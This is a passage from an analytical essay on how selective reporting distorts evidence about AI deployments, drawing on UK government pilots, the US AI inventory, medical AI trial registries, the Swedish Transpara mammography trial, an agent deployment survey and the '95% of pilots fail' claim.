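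Therefore, only one of the three promoted tools, Whitemail, was still in use about two months later. According to an internal assessment in the released documents, people whose letters it scanned did "not need to know about their involvement". Turn2us, a charity, objected because the letters could contain medical and financial details.

Six dropped prototypes do not give a failure rate, because the total number of prototypes is missing. A government spokesperson told Toth that such projects are deliberately short and that not all are meant to last. A department that tries ten cheap prototypes and keeps two may be spending its money well. But if most prototypes are meant to end, a department that promotes them will often be promoting something it is about to drop, and few readers will learn that it was dropped.

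The spokesperson gave no reason for any particular closure. Aigent might have left out important medical evidence, cost too much or lost its funding. Another benefits agency considering a similar tool would need to know which, since only the first would be evidence that AI does this job badly.

### Why four pilots closed

In January 2025 the British government also launched Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. TechRadar's *'Humphrey' government AI assistant looks to slash UK public sector red tape* listed five tools at the launch. Consult summarised responses to public consultations, Parlex searched parliamentary debates, Minute transcribed meetings, Redbox summarised policy documents and helped prepare briefings, and Lex helped with legal research.

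By May 2026 the government had closed Redbox, Parlex, Caddy (a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice) and Medguard (a support tool for pharmacists). *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (Global Government Forum, 2026) describes all four as part of Humphrey. Caddy and Medguard were not on TechRadar's list, so the government may have added them later. Work continues on Consult and on Extract, which digitises old planning documents.

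The closures became public when Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), a letter the minister, Ian Murray, had sent it three weeks earlier. Murray said the pilots had shown that AI can make offices more efficient, but that "several of these are now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". The government would move the staff to problems in areas such as housing and education.

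The explanation is believable for Redbox. According to *DSIT - Redbox*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's entry for the tool in a public register, it was built because departments did not have Copilot or ChatGPT, and the Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT. Once Microsoft's assistant became widely available to civil servants, Redbox had less to offer. The explanation is less obviously right for Caddy and Medguard, which served particular professions, and Murray wrote "several" rather than "all".

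Counting these four closures as four failures of AI would probably be too pessimistic. If officials stopped using Redbox because they had Copilot, they were still using AI, and perhaps a better tool. The closures do not show that the tools worked well either. Global Government Forum quotes no figures for the efficiency that Murray said the pilots had demonstrated.

### Redbox at the business department

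The Department for Business and Trade had meanwhile copied Redbox's open-source code and built its own version, which outlasted the original. The department wrote about its version often enough for a reader to follow it for almost two years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | A blog post quotes satisfied users from a first trial of 15 people |
| December 2024 to March 2025 | The department runs a larger trial, with about 200 people |
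| April 2025 | A second post explains how the department will evaluate the trial |
| October 2025 | The tool's entry appears in the British register |
| December 2025 | The central government team retires the original Redbox code |
| February 2026 | A third post announces a new name, DBT Assist, and new features |
| 28 September 2026 | The evaluation of the trial appears |

In the first post, *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT* (2024), Laing cautioned that it was early days. The 15 participants came from places such as the offices of the department's most senior official and its chief scientific adviser, so they were not typical staff. One policy adviser had used Redbox to find themes in a set of documents. It missed changes in the labour market, the theme the adviser was looking for, but produced others that the adviser considered valid. Laing presented this as a benefit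 because it counteracted the adviser's professional biases. An evaluator counting omissions might have recorded this as an error.

The planned evaluation was much more thorough. *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) described a survey before and after people received Redbox, and a week-long diary like the one in the Copilot trial. A second phase would compare Redbox with Copilot, partly by studying people who had both, and would weigh each tool's cost against its benefits. This could show whether Redbox was worth building when Microsoft already sold a similar tool.

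The results took 18 months to appear. The department published its Copilot results about eight months after that trial ended in December 2024, according to the publication page of the Department for Business and Trade's *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot* (2025). As the months passed, an outsider who knew about the planned Redbox evaluation had some reason to suspect bad news, but the delay could also have had innocent causes. The comparison could not start until the Copilot results were ready, and in July 2026 the government replaced the department with a larger one that also covers science and innovation.

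The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) covers the tool's benefits and challenges and the staff's attitudes to AI. Its announcement page gives none of the results, which are in an attached 53-page document. Someone who reads only the announcements will therefore see the praise from the first trial but no findings from the second.

The evaluation came too late to help outsiders decide whether to copy the tool. More than seven months earlier, Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) had recommended the department's approach to the rest of government in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*. They advised others to "measure carefully before claiming efficiency gains", and supported their account by quoting a policy adviser who called one feature "impressive". Readers outside the department had not seen any results by then, though colleagues inside it may have seen early ones.

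The tool had also changed. In February 2025 it generated answers with Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in March 2024. The model was two and a half years old by the time the evaluation appeared. The department had also replaced the blank chat box with separate tools for particular jobs, such as checking drafts of advice to ministers. Dennen and Chernbumroong argue that the most valuable government tools are not the most general ones. This fits with the closure of the original Redbox, a general chat tool that had to compete directly with Copilot.

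### Collecting lessons from pilots

In a survey by the national auditor, 70% of government bodies said they were piloting or planning AI tools, but the Public Accounts Committee found few examples of successful large-scale use. It also found that nobody systematically gathered lessons from pilots, and it feared that departments would pay to repeat one another's work. In March 2025 it therefore recommended that the technology department set up a way to collect and share information about pilots and their evaluations.

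The government replied that June. According to TechMarketView's *Government AI response* (2025), the department acknowledged the criticisms and promised concrete action. TechMarketView found the commitments encouraging but thought the reply also showed how little the government's approach to technology had changed. The department wrote to the committee again about its recommendations in November 2025.

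The main channel for sharing lessons is now the AI Knowledge Hub, a government website that the department was already planning when the committee reported. According to Murray's letter, the findings from the closed pilots would go there. Public bodies and charities can email an account of how they have used AI, and the editors decide whether to publish it.

According to the AI Knowledge Hub, new content must be a practical summary, show evidence that users need it, avoid duplicating existing content, and inform, empower or inspire the use of AI. An account of a failed pilot could qualify because it may be very informative, but the editors also choose content for its effect on adoption, and their main aim is to share "what works in practice". A team whose tool did not work would also have to volunteer its account to a website for people who want success stories.

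The editors also update or remove pages to keep the site accurate. This protects readers from outdated advice, but it may also remove the only public record of a tool that a department later abandoned. The editors don't claim that the site is comprehensive, and calculating a success rate from it would be a mistake.

### What the Exemplars review counts

In August 2025 the government announced the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a group of projects in areas such as health, justice and education. One drafts hospital discharge summaries from patients' records. The Government Digital Service explained in *The Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2025) that it had identified many possible uses of AI and selected the most promising. It promised to stop projects that performed badly and to record lessons from all of them, "whether they succeed or not".

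Choosing projects for their promise misleads readers less than choosing them for their results. The Exemplars should do better than an average government AI project, but officials picked them before anyone knew how they would turn out. If the government published every result, readers could fairly judge how often its most promising projects succeed.

According to the same post, the government's AI developers had built 22 prototypes in the previous 12 months, a figure that showcases usually omit. Eleven had reached alpha, when a team tests its ideas, or beta, when it tries a working version with users. The other 11 may have failed or may have been newer. Reaching beta also doesn't mean that a tool works, and Redbox was in beta before it closed.

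Ten months later, the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reviewed the results. It gave figures for two projects. AI had summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service, which supervises offenders in the community. A fund for AI in hospital diagnosis had supported millions of scans.

Both figures measure how much people used the tools. If one in 100 of the meeting summaries contained a serious mistake, the probation service would have 1,500 misleading records, and if one in 1,000 did, it would have 150. The review reports no error rate, so either is possible. It also says the tools reduced paperwork for probation staff and sped up scan results, but does not give the hours saved or the reduction in waiting times.

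The review is more candid about the programme as a whole. Expanding projects beyond a pilot proved slow and expensive, and teams had trouble with contracts, data and showing early on that their tools were valuable. Departments kept duplicating each other's work, a waste the Public Accounts Committee had warned about a year earlier. The government now plans to support a few large projects instead of many small ones.

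However, the review does not name any project that stopped or performed badly, or give the number of Exemplars or the number that expanded. It therefore only partly fulfils the promise to document failures. A department can learn from it that data and contracts often cause trouble, but not which tools had trouble or how often.

Outside auditors can supply some of the missing detail. In October 2026 the National Audit Office published *Productivity improvement*, a case study of how the probation service tested, introduced and evaluated Justice Transcribe, a transcription tool for probation officers. The auditors had no stake in making the tool look good, so their account of this deployment is more trustworthy than the service's own would be. But the case study is the first in a series about steps public bodies have taken to improve productivity, so the auditors probably won't choose many tools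 that made no difference.

### What a British transparency record contains

Public bodies in Britain describe their AI tools in a common format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record opens with a short description for the public. Longer sections cover who owns and supplied the tool, why the organisation wanted it, how it affects decisions, how staff check its output, which models and data it uses, and what could go wrong. The two versions of Redbox each have a record, so readers can compare what different departments wrote in the same fields.

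| Field | Original Redbox | Business department's Redbox |
|---|---|---|
| Users in February 2025 | Over 2,000, rising by about 150 a week | About 200, of whom some 50 were active each day |
| Benefit | Users report large gains in productivity, without figures | Better efficiency and easier access to information, without figures |
| Model performance | "Redbox passed testing by the i.AI team", its own developers | Claude 3 Sonnet's scores on general benchmarks |
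| Phase | Beta/Pilot | Beta/Pilot |

The Department for Business and Trade's *DBT: Redbox* lists test scores that include 79% on general reasoning and 92.3% on school mathematics. These scores measure the model the department bought, not how often Redbox summarised a trade document correctly. The record also sets out the plan for evaluating the trial, but neither record has a field for a trial's results or the reason a tool closed.

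A record can stay online after the tool it describes is gone. In February 2026, two months after the central team retired Redbox's code, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's record of the tool was still online, listing it as in beta and mentioning plans to offer it more widely. The publication date, April 2025, might make a careful reader wonder whether the record was current, but anyone who counted live government AI tools from the register would have included Redbox.

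Registers can also miss abandoned tools when departments publish records late. The business department published its record in October 2025, more than six months after the trial had ended, but the record still described the end of the trial as a future event. If the department had dropped the tool in March, it might never have published a record. A register avoids this selection effect only if departments have to add each tool before they know how it turned out.

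Coverage was also poor for a long time. In January 2025 the register held only 33 records for the whole public sector, according to the Public Accounts Committee. Yet seven in ten of the government bodies surveyed were already piloting or planning AI tools. According to Murray's letter, the mandatory rollout of the standard was continuing.

### The US inventory

US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year, and the White House budget office combines the lists. The combined inventory for 2025 has about 3,600 entries from 41 agencies. It covers uses in preparation, pilots, systems in operation and retired systems. The military and parts of the intelligence services are exempt, as is research not meant to produce a tool for the agency itself.

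Agencies give each entry a category and a stage of development, and should also give it a permanent identification number. For "high-impact" uses, those in which AI is the principal basis for an important decision or action, they must also describe testing before launch, the assessment of likely effects, monitoring, and how people can appeal. Brookings's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation.

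Published totals for the 2024 inventory differ, and the right one to compare with the 2025 total of 3,600 is about 2,130. Brookings reports that the total rose 69% from 2024 to 2025, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130 (3,600 / 1.69). It also reports that 351 entries affecting people's rights or safety made up 16.5% of the 2024 list, which implies nearly the same total. A lower figure of about 1,700 appears to come from the first combined list in December 2024, before agencies had added all their entries.

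Some of the growth since then comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but a spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's actual use of AI had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). It had started to include research projects that it previously left out. Without NASA, the total rose by about 50%.

About 9% of the 2025 entries in the American list, or some 320, are retired. Anyone can look these up, whereas finding closed projects in the British government took freedom of information requests and a letter to Parliament. The 9% isn't a failure rate, and the figure changes considerably with the denominator. Many entries are too new for an agency to have retired them. If all the retired systems were already on the 2024 list, agencies retired about 15% of that list. Nearly 60% of entries are still in preparation or in a pilot.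 If all the retired systems had got past the pilot stage, they make up over a fifth of those that did.

The "retired" label also does not show why an agency stopped using a system. The agency may have found that the system made too many mistakes, replaced it with a better one or finished the job it was for. The additional questions about high-impact systems concern how agencies control risks, and the answers do not show whether a system did what the agency wanted. The inventory is therefore a good source for counting reported and retired AI uses, but a poor one for judging how well they worked.

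Systems are also hard to follow from one year to the next. Some agencies do not keep the required identification numbers, and the combined list for 2024 omits them. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, and found just over 1,000 matches, about half of the 2024 list. Among those matches, 32 systems had lost the label for risky uses and eight had gained it. More than half of the 32 lost it because the agency judged that AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

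Entries can also lose detail from one year to the next. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs described in 2024 how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses, but gave less detail in 2025. The department may still take the same precautions. Friedler could see the change because each year's list is a separate publication. For the half of the 2024 entries without a match, an outsider cannot easily tell whether an agency renamed the system, merged it with another or stopped using it without marking it as retired.

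## Medical AI and academic deployment reports

Medicine comes closest to requiring people to register their work before they know the results. Before a clinical trial enrols its first patient, researchers can describe it on a public website such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs. They state what they will test, how many patients they need and which measurement, called the primary outcome, will decide whether the treatment worked. The registry gives each trial a number, and anyone can later search for papers that include it. If no paper appears, outsiders at least know that the trial is missing from the published literature.

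Researchers do not always register trials in time. He, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles* that since 2004 an international committee of medical editors has required registration before a trial enrols anyone. They also found 181 articles on AI trials that appeared less than a year after the trial began, and they suspect that some researchers registered late because a journal insisted on registration. Late entries weaken the protection a register offers, as in the British register of AI tools.

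### From registration to publication

*Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* examined 842 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov that had finished by the end of 2023. Within three years of finishing, 149 of them (17.7%) had disclosed results, either in a journal or on the registry.

Some of the 842 studies had finished only weeks before the search, so they had little time to report results. *Correction* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025), a notice published a month after the paper, therefore replaced the 17.7% reporting rate in the summary with the rate for studies that had finished before 2021.

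| Finished before 2021 | Studies | Results on the registry | Results in a journal | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 316 | 7.0% | 16.5% | 20.6% |
| Trials | 136 | 11.0% | 25.0% | 30.1% |
| Randomised trials | 74 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 36.5% |

The 180 studies that were not trials were observational, meaning researchers collected data without assigning anyone to a treatment. Only 13% of them disclosed results.

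Trials without AI have usually had higher reporting rates. The rates that Maru and colleagues compare with their 30.1% include 61% within two years for cancer trials and 46% within 30 months for trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. However, many of the researchers in those trials may have been required to report. *Studies of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the registry requires results only from certain types of trial, and few AI studies come under US medical regulation. The three-year rate was 31%, about the same as for AI, among trials approved by one Spanish hospital's ethics committee long before the current wave of AI.

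Commercial motives do not obviously explain why so many studies go unpublished either. Companies published 14% of their studies in journals within three years, compared with 12% for hospitals and 15% for universities. Publication rates varied more with study design and size. Researchers published 25% of randomised trials but only 12% of other studies, and 31% of trials with more than 1,000 participants but only 17% of smaller ones. The published record is therefore more rigorous than the research as a whole. If weak designs tend to exaggerate benefits, this selection could make published results less optimistic.

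A count that starts when studies finish leaves out those that never finish. If researchers stop a trial early because the AI is doing badly, they should mark it "terminated", and it will not be among the 842. *Planned but ever published?* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2024) counts from the start of each study instead. It followed 928 registered studies that planned to build or test a tool for predicting patients' risk, and estimated that 27% produced a paper within ten years of starting. The estimate includes studies that stalled, but also slow ones that may yet report. When the records were downloaded, 35% of the studies were still recruiting patients. Another 8% had already finished when researchers registered them.

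### How a search can miss a published trial

All these rates depend on matching registry entries to papers. Maru and colleagues searched two databases for each study's registration number, mainly in titles, abstracts and a field reserved for such numbers. They also checked the papers listed in the registry. A paper counted only if its title, abstract or keywords mentioned AI. A trial would look unpublished if its authors gave the number only in the main text, or described their software as a "risk score" without mentioning AI.

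White and colleagues' work gives an idea of how many papers a search by registry number misses, because they also used a machine learning tool that looks for papers resembling the registry entry. Of the 170 matching papers they found, 18 (11%) turned up only through the tool. If Maru and colleagues missed the same share, their journal publication rate would rise from 16.5% to about 18.5%. The true number of missed papers could be higher, because White and colleagues checked only the tool's best match for each study. Still, missed papers probably account for only a small share of the studies that appear to have no results. Preprints account for even fewer, since only eight of those 693 studies had a preprint that carried their registry number.

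How a study defines a published trial can affect its publication rate more than the papers it misses. He et al. found 3,710 registered trials of AI, of which 1,106 had finished. They found journal articles for 380 trials and reported this as 34% of the finished ones. But they had searched for articles from all 3,710 trials, so some of the 380 may not have been marked as finished, and the 34% may be too high. Dividing by all 3,710 gives 10%, which is too low because it counts trials that are still running. Unlike Maru et al., they also set no three-year limit, so their rate should be higher in any case.

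### Results on the registry and in the journal

A registry can also reveal selective outcome reporting, because it may contain results that the journal article leaves out. In He and colleagues' study, 101 trials had results posted on a registry. Of these, 26 also had journal articles, and two of the 26 had more than one, giving 28 articles to compare.

None of the 28 articles agreed completely with the registry. Fifteen (53.6%) included fewer secondary outcomes than the registry did. These are additional measurements that do not decide whether a trial succeeded. Fifteen included fewer adverse events, such as complications. Only two included fewer primary outcomes, while four included more.

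He and colleagues call it selective reporting whenever an article contains fewer results than the registry. This does not establish that the authors left out unfavourable results, since a journal article has limited space and some authors may have kept secondary results for another paper. Comparing the missing results with the published ones would be a way to check, but the data for 26 of the 28 articles were too incomplete to compare secondary outcomes. The omitted harms are more worrying, because a doctor who reads only the article may think the system safer than it was. The rate of adverse events differed between the article and the registry in five of the seven cases where He and colleagues could compare them.

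The 53.6% is also imprecise because it comes from only 28 articles, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 70%. Only about 2% of finished trials had results reported in both places, as these 26 did, and less open researchers may leave out more.

A study by He and colleagues found that 96% of systematic reviews of medical AI searched only databases of publications. Such a search would have missed the results of the 75 trials that posted them on a registry but had no matching article.

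### Registered trials of devices on the market

By 5 December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, most of them software for reading scans. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials of these devices and found them for 34. Of those 34, twelve had results on the registry, twelve had a journal article and three had a trial that measured patient outcomes such as death or serious illness.

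Most AI devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, which does not require a new trial. Most of the other 1,323 devices therefore probably had no trial results to hide, so it would be wrong to count them all as hidden failures. When no trial was run, doctors lack evidence about whether the device helps patients, but publication bias is not the reason.

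Publication bias could still affect the 34 trials. The twelve devices with results on the registry may overlap with the twelve that have an article, so between 12 and 24 devices have public results. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that negative findings seldom appear, but their count does not cover whether the missing results were positive or negative. Publishing every result would also not answer the question patients care about, because 28 of the 34 trials had a primary outcome such as accuracy, which can look good in a developer's own tests and poor elsewhere, as it did with the Epic Sepsis Model.

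The count of 34 is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials by extracting registration numbers from the FDA's published summaries of authorised devices. They could not open every summary, and a trial that began after authorisation would be unlikely to appear in one. They seem to have missed at least one very large trial, in which Swedish researchers tested the breast-screening software Transpara, although they cite an early report from it in their introduction. The trial is on ClinicalTrials.gov, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as FDA-approved. But none of the 34 trials is listed as taking place entirely in one country outside the United States, though one has an unknown location.

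### What an 81% success rate can mean

Most published trials of medical AI have favourable results. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 randomised trials published between January 2018 and November 2023. The primary outcome was favourable in 70 of them, or 81%. AI was significantly better than the alternative in 65 of those 70 and non-inferior in the other five, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand.

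The 81% success rate looks suspicious given how many trials never report, and Han and colleagues think publication bias is likely, but a high rate can also arise without it. Researchers rarely start an expensive trial of a tool that did badly in earlier tests. They usually recruit enough patients to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting the benefit they expect, so if every tool worked as expected and every trial were published, 80% to 90% would succeed. Many also chose an outcome that suits AI. In 46 of the 86 trials, that outcome was diagnostic performance, such as how many bowel growths doctors found when software highlighted suspicious areas on the screen. Just four groups ran 24 of the 37 gastroenterology trials, so a single good product could account for several successes.

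Researchers leave studies unpublished for many reasons other than a bad result, so unpublished trials do not prove bias either. If researchers disclose the results of 36.5% of randomised trials, as Maru and colleagues found, and 81% of those results are favourable, then out of 100 trials about 30 would be known successes, 7 known failures and 63 unknown. The true success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from studies of different sets of trials.

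The selection ratio expresses the same uncertainty another way. The published odds of success are 70 to 16, or about 4.4. If successes and failures are equally likely to be published, the true success rate is 81%. If successes are three times as likely to be published, it is 59%, and if they are ten times as likely, it is 30%.

Finding the ratio requires knowing how the unpublished trials turned out, which researchers learned for antidepressants from the US regulator's files. For AI, researchers could start with the 75 trials that have results on a registry but no matching article. If far fewer than 81% of them succeeded, that would be much stronger evidence of bias than either the 81% success rate or the number of missing papers. However, trials with results on a registry may differ from those with no reported results.

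Side measurements in published trials may also be informative, because they seldom decide whether a trial gets published. Han and colleagues found that 52 trials reported how long the work took. AI made it significantly faster in 18 and significantly slower in 13, with no clear difference in 21. These results are much more mixed than the headline success rate of 81%. They don't show that the primary outcomes are biased, since AI may well improve detection while slowing doctors down. But a hospital that expects to save time should give the timing results more weight than the headline rate.

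### The Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish trial of Transpara is a good example of a favourable result that selection had little chance to distort. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* on 105,934 women who were randomly assigned to this double reading or to screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software estimated the cancer risk in each mammogram. One radiologist then read those rated low or intermediate risk, and two read those rated high risk, with the software's findings to help them.

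The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two rounds of screening or within two years of the last one. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. This outcome made the test harder, because software can find more cancers at screening without reducing the number that turn up later. AI would count as non-inferior if the researchers could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading.

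*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the detection rates from an earlier report of the same trial, along with a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading work.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
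| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit is just inside the 20% margin, so AI passed the test. The interval also includes zero difference, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, and most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports groups of 53,043 and 52,872 women. Screening with AI therefore found about 340 cancers and missed about 82 that appeared later, while double reading found about 260 and missed about 93. Some of the 80 or so extra cancers found with AI may have been slow-growing and would never have caused trouble. Only longer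 follow-up could settle this.

The trial's design prevented most of the ways failures disappear from case studies. The researchers could not choose the primary outcome after seeing the data, and they left only 19 women out of the analysis, whereas 64% of the civil servants with a Copilot licence never answered the survey. They also published an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI found more cancers at that stage (6.1 per 1,000 against 5.1), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Public bodies and cancer organisations paid for the work. If AI had failed, the trial could still have gone unpublished, but the registry entry would have made the missing results easy to notice.

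Selection can return when others report the result. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reported to journalists that AI "achieved a 12% reduction" in interval cancers, but omitted the confidence interval. Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026) began with a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers. That figure compares 75 cancers with 89, and Gommers and colleagues presented the comparison only as descriptive.

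A sound result may also not apply elsewhere. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist, praised the trial in comments to Science Media Centre Spain but noted that it covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists had moderate to high experience. Hall reports that the software was Transpara 1.7.0, and the main result appeared almost five years after the first woman joined. A clinic that buys a later version or has less experienced staff has good evidence that this approach can work, but less certainty about its own results.

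### A survey of agents that reached users

Outside medicine, academics who study deployments rarely have a registry to start from, so they have to find people willing to talk. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how companies build AI agents that real users depend on. They interviewed 20 teams, starting with large technology companies in their professional network and expanding from there. They also advertised a survey at events on AI agents, in a University of California, Berkeley online course, and on social media, and received 306 valid responses.

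The main analysis covers only the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. All 20 interviews also concerned production systems (14) or pilots (6). This excluded agents that never reached a pilot and agents that a company had tried and withdrawn. The exclusion suited the researchers' aim of describing successful systems, but it limits what a reader can conclude about why those systems succeeded.

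Pan and colleagues report that 68% of the deployed agents carried out at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and they conclude that teams achieve reliability by keeping their systems simple and controllable. That may be right, but testing it requires the same figure for abandoned agents. If that figure were also 68%, short runs would not explain success, whereas a figure of 30% would make the case for short runs much stronger. The unfiltered responses in the appendix allow a partial comparison with agents still in development, but those agents have not failed.

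Among respondents who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent. Selection affects this result even more directly, because a team that preferred the alternative would usually not have deployed an agent and so would not have been in the analysis. A company therefore cannot use the 83% to estimate how likely an agent is to beat what it already has.

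Respondents also named reliability as their biggest development challenge, and selection strengthens this conclusion. These teams' agents had reached real users, and teams that gave up probably had at least as much trouble with reliability. It is therefore unlikely to be less of a problem among agents in general.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say that company policies influenced who accepted an interview and that survey respondents probably came disproportionately from their own networks. They ask readers to treat the findings as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Company policies could bias the findings in either direction, since a bank with a very reliable agent may forbid its staff to discuss it. Nobody outside the companies checked how reliable the agents were, but the researchers are pursuing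 direct audits. They collected their data between April and November 2025, when the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken.

### Do authors hide what AI costs?

Researchers who compare AI with older methods could also mislead readers by publishing computing costs only when AI looks good. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) tested for this in 27 scientific disciplines in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*. They studied comparisons of methods in research papers rather than deployments, but their work is a rare check on selective reporting outside medicine. In 1,122 comparisons where AI replaced either a traditional statistical method or a simulation based on scientific laws, they tested whether authors gave a numerical computing cost more often when AI performed better. They found no link (p = 0.814, meaning that if no link existed,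 a difference at least this large would arise by chance about four times in five).

This is some evidence against one kind of bias, but the test compared cost reporting with how well AI performed, not with how much it cost. Authors embarrassed by a high cost might omit the number however well the AI performed. Manso and colleagues recorded the direction of the cost difference even where authors gave no number, and readers can use their published tables to calculate how often authors gave a number.

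| AI compared with the older method | Comparisons | With a numerical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper | 237 | 45% |
| Better but more expensive | 512 | 38% |
| Worse but cheaper | 156 | 58% |
| Worse and more expensive | 217 | 22% |

Authors gave a number in about 50% of the cases where AI was cheaper, but in only 33% of those where it was more expensive. The test did not detect this difference because the high rate for AI that was worse but cheaper offset the low rate for AI that was both worse and more expensive.

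The gap could arise without concealment. AI usually needs less computation than a simulation and more than a statistical method. Authors who compare it with simulations report computation figures more often (46% against 36%), perhaps because they use AI for its speed. That difference accounts for about a third of the gap. Authors may also see little point in timing a method that has already proved less accurate.

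The sample may also be selected by cost. Manso and colleagues began with 880 papers but kept only the 268 that reported performance and gave some indication of cost, so papers that did not mention cost could not count as evidence against their findings. Some of their search terms, such as "speedup" for fluid dynamics, would also tend to find papers in which AI was faster.

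## Failure surveys and incident databases

Failures can also be over-represented. Journalists look for AI projects that went wrong, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice makes a better story than one that answers correctly. Companies that sell a new kind of AI also benefit when the existing kind looks bad.

The best-known failure statistic is the claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. The claim goes back to *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a study from Project NANDA. The project began at MIT and develops ways for AI agents to work together.

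### Five in a hundred or five in twenty

Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They estimated how many organisations had reached each stage of adoption with general chatbots such as ChatGPT and with custom tools, which are built or bought for a particular task.

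| Share of all organisations | General chatbots | Custom tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

The 95% seems to count every organisation that did not implement a custom tool, including the 80% that never piloted one. Out of every 100 organisations, 20 ran a pilot and five succeeded, a success rate of 25%. Wiblin (2026) made this correction in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. The same calculation gives a success rate of 80% for general chatbots.

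The one-quarter estimate is very uncertain. If the figures come from the 52 interviews, about ten organisations had piloted a custom tool and two or three had succeeded. With three successes out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. The organisations were also not a random sample. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that those willing to discuss their difficulties may have been unusually experimental or unusually cautious.

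The share of pilots that succeeded may also differ from the share of organisations that did. If each of the 20 organisations ran five pilots, and the five successful organisations each succeeded with one, then 95 of 100 pilots failed and the headline is right. If each organisation ran only one pilot, 75% failed. The interviewers' questions included how many pilots an organisation had launched since January 2024 and how many of those it now used at scale. The answers could have given a success rate per pilot, but Challapally and colleagues published only shares of organisations. The claim that 95% of pilots fail is therefore unsupported, though nobody has shown that it is false.

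### What counted as success

A custom tool counted as a success in the 5% figure if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that staff used every day but that only paid for itself would not qualify. The study's appendix instead defines success as use beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and says the researchers measured financial returns six months after the pilot.

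Challapally and colleagues report that companies with over $100 million in revenue took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, so six months is short for a large company. They concede that the short period may have made success look rarer than it was.

Companies also drop tools that work. When the researchers asked what held projects back, the top answer was unwillingness to adopt new tools. Concern about the quality of the AI's output came second, but the ratings do not show how many pilots ended because of poor quality. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but the lawyer kept using ChatGPT for drafts because it gave better results. The firm's tool had failed, but the lawyer still used AI for the work, much as Copilot replaced the British government's Redbox.

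### Figures that conflict

Challapally and colleagues use the 5% figure for four different quantities: the share of organisations getting any return, the share of "integrated AI pilots" earning millions, the share of custom tools that reach production, and the share of large companies with AI built into their work at scale. It is unlikely that all four are 5%. The claim that 95% of organisations get "zero return" is also hard to reconcile with the 40% that had implemented general chatbots, unless the time those chatbots save has no value.

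The study also reports that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools built in-house. The overall rate for the same tools must then fall between 33% and 67%, so neither 5% nor 25% can be right. A table in the study gives almost the same two numbers under the heading "% of Deployments". If that heading is correct, the numbers are shares of the successful tools, about two-thirds of which came from partners, rather than success rates. Challapally and colleagues do not give the counts, and as few as three successes, two from partners and one built in-house, would produce these figures.

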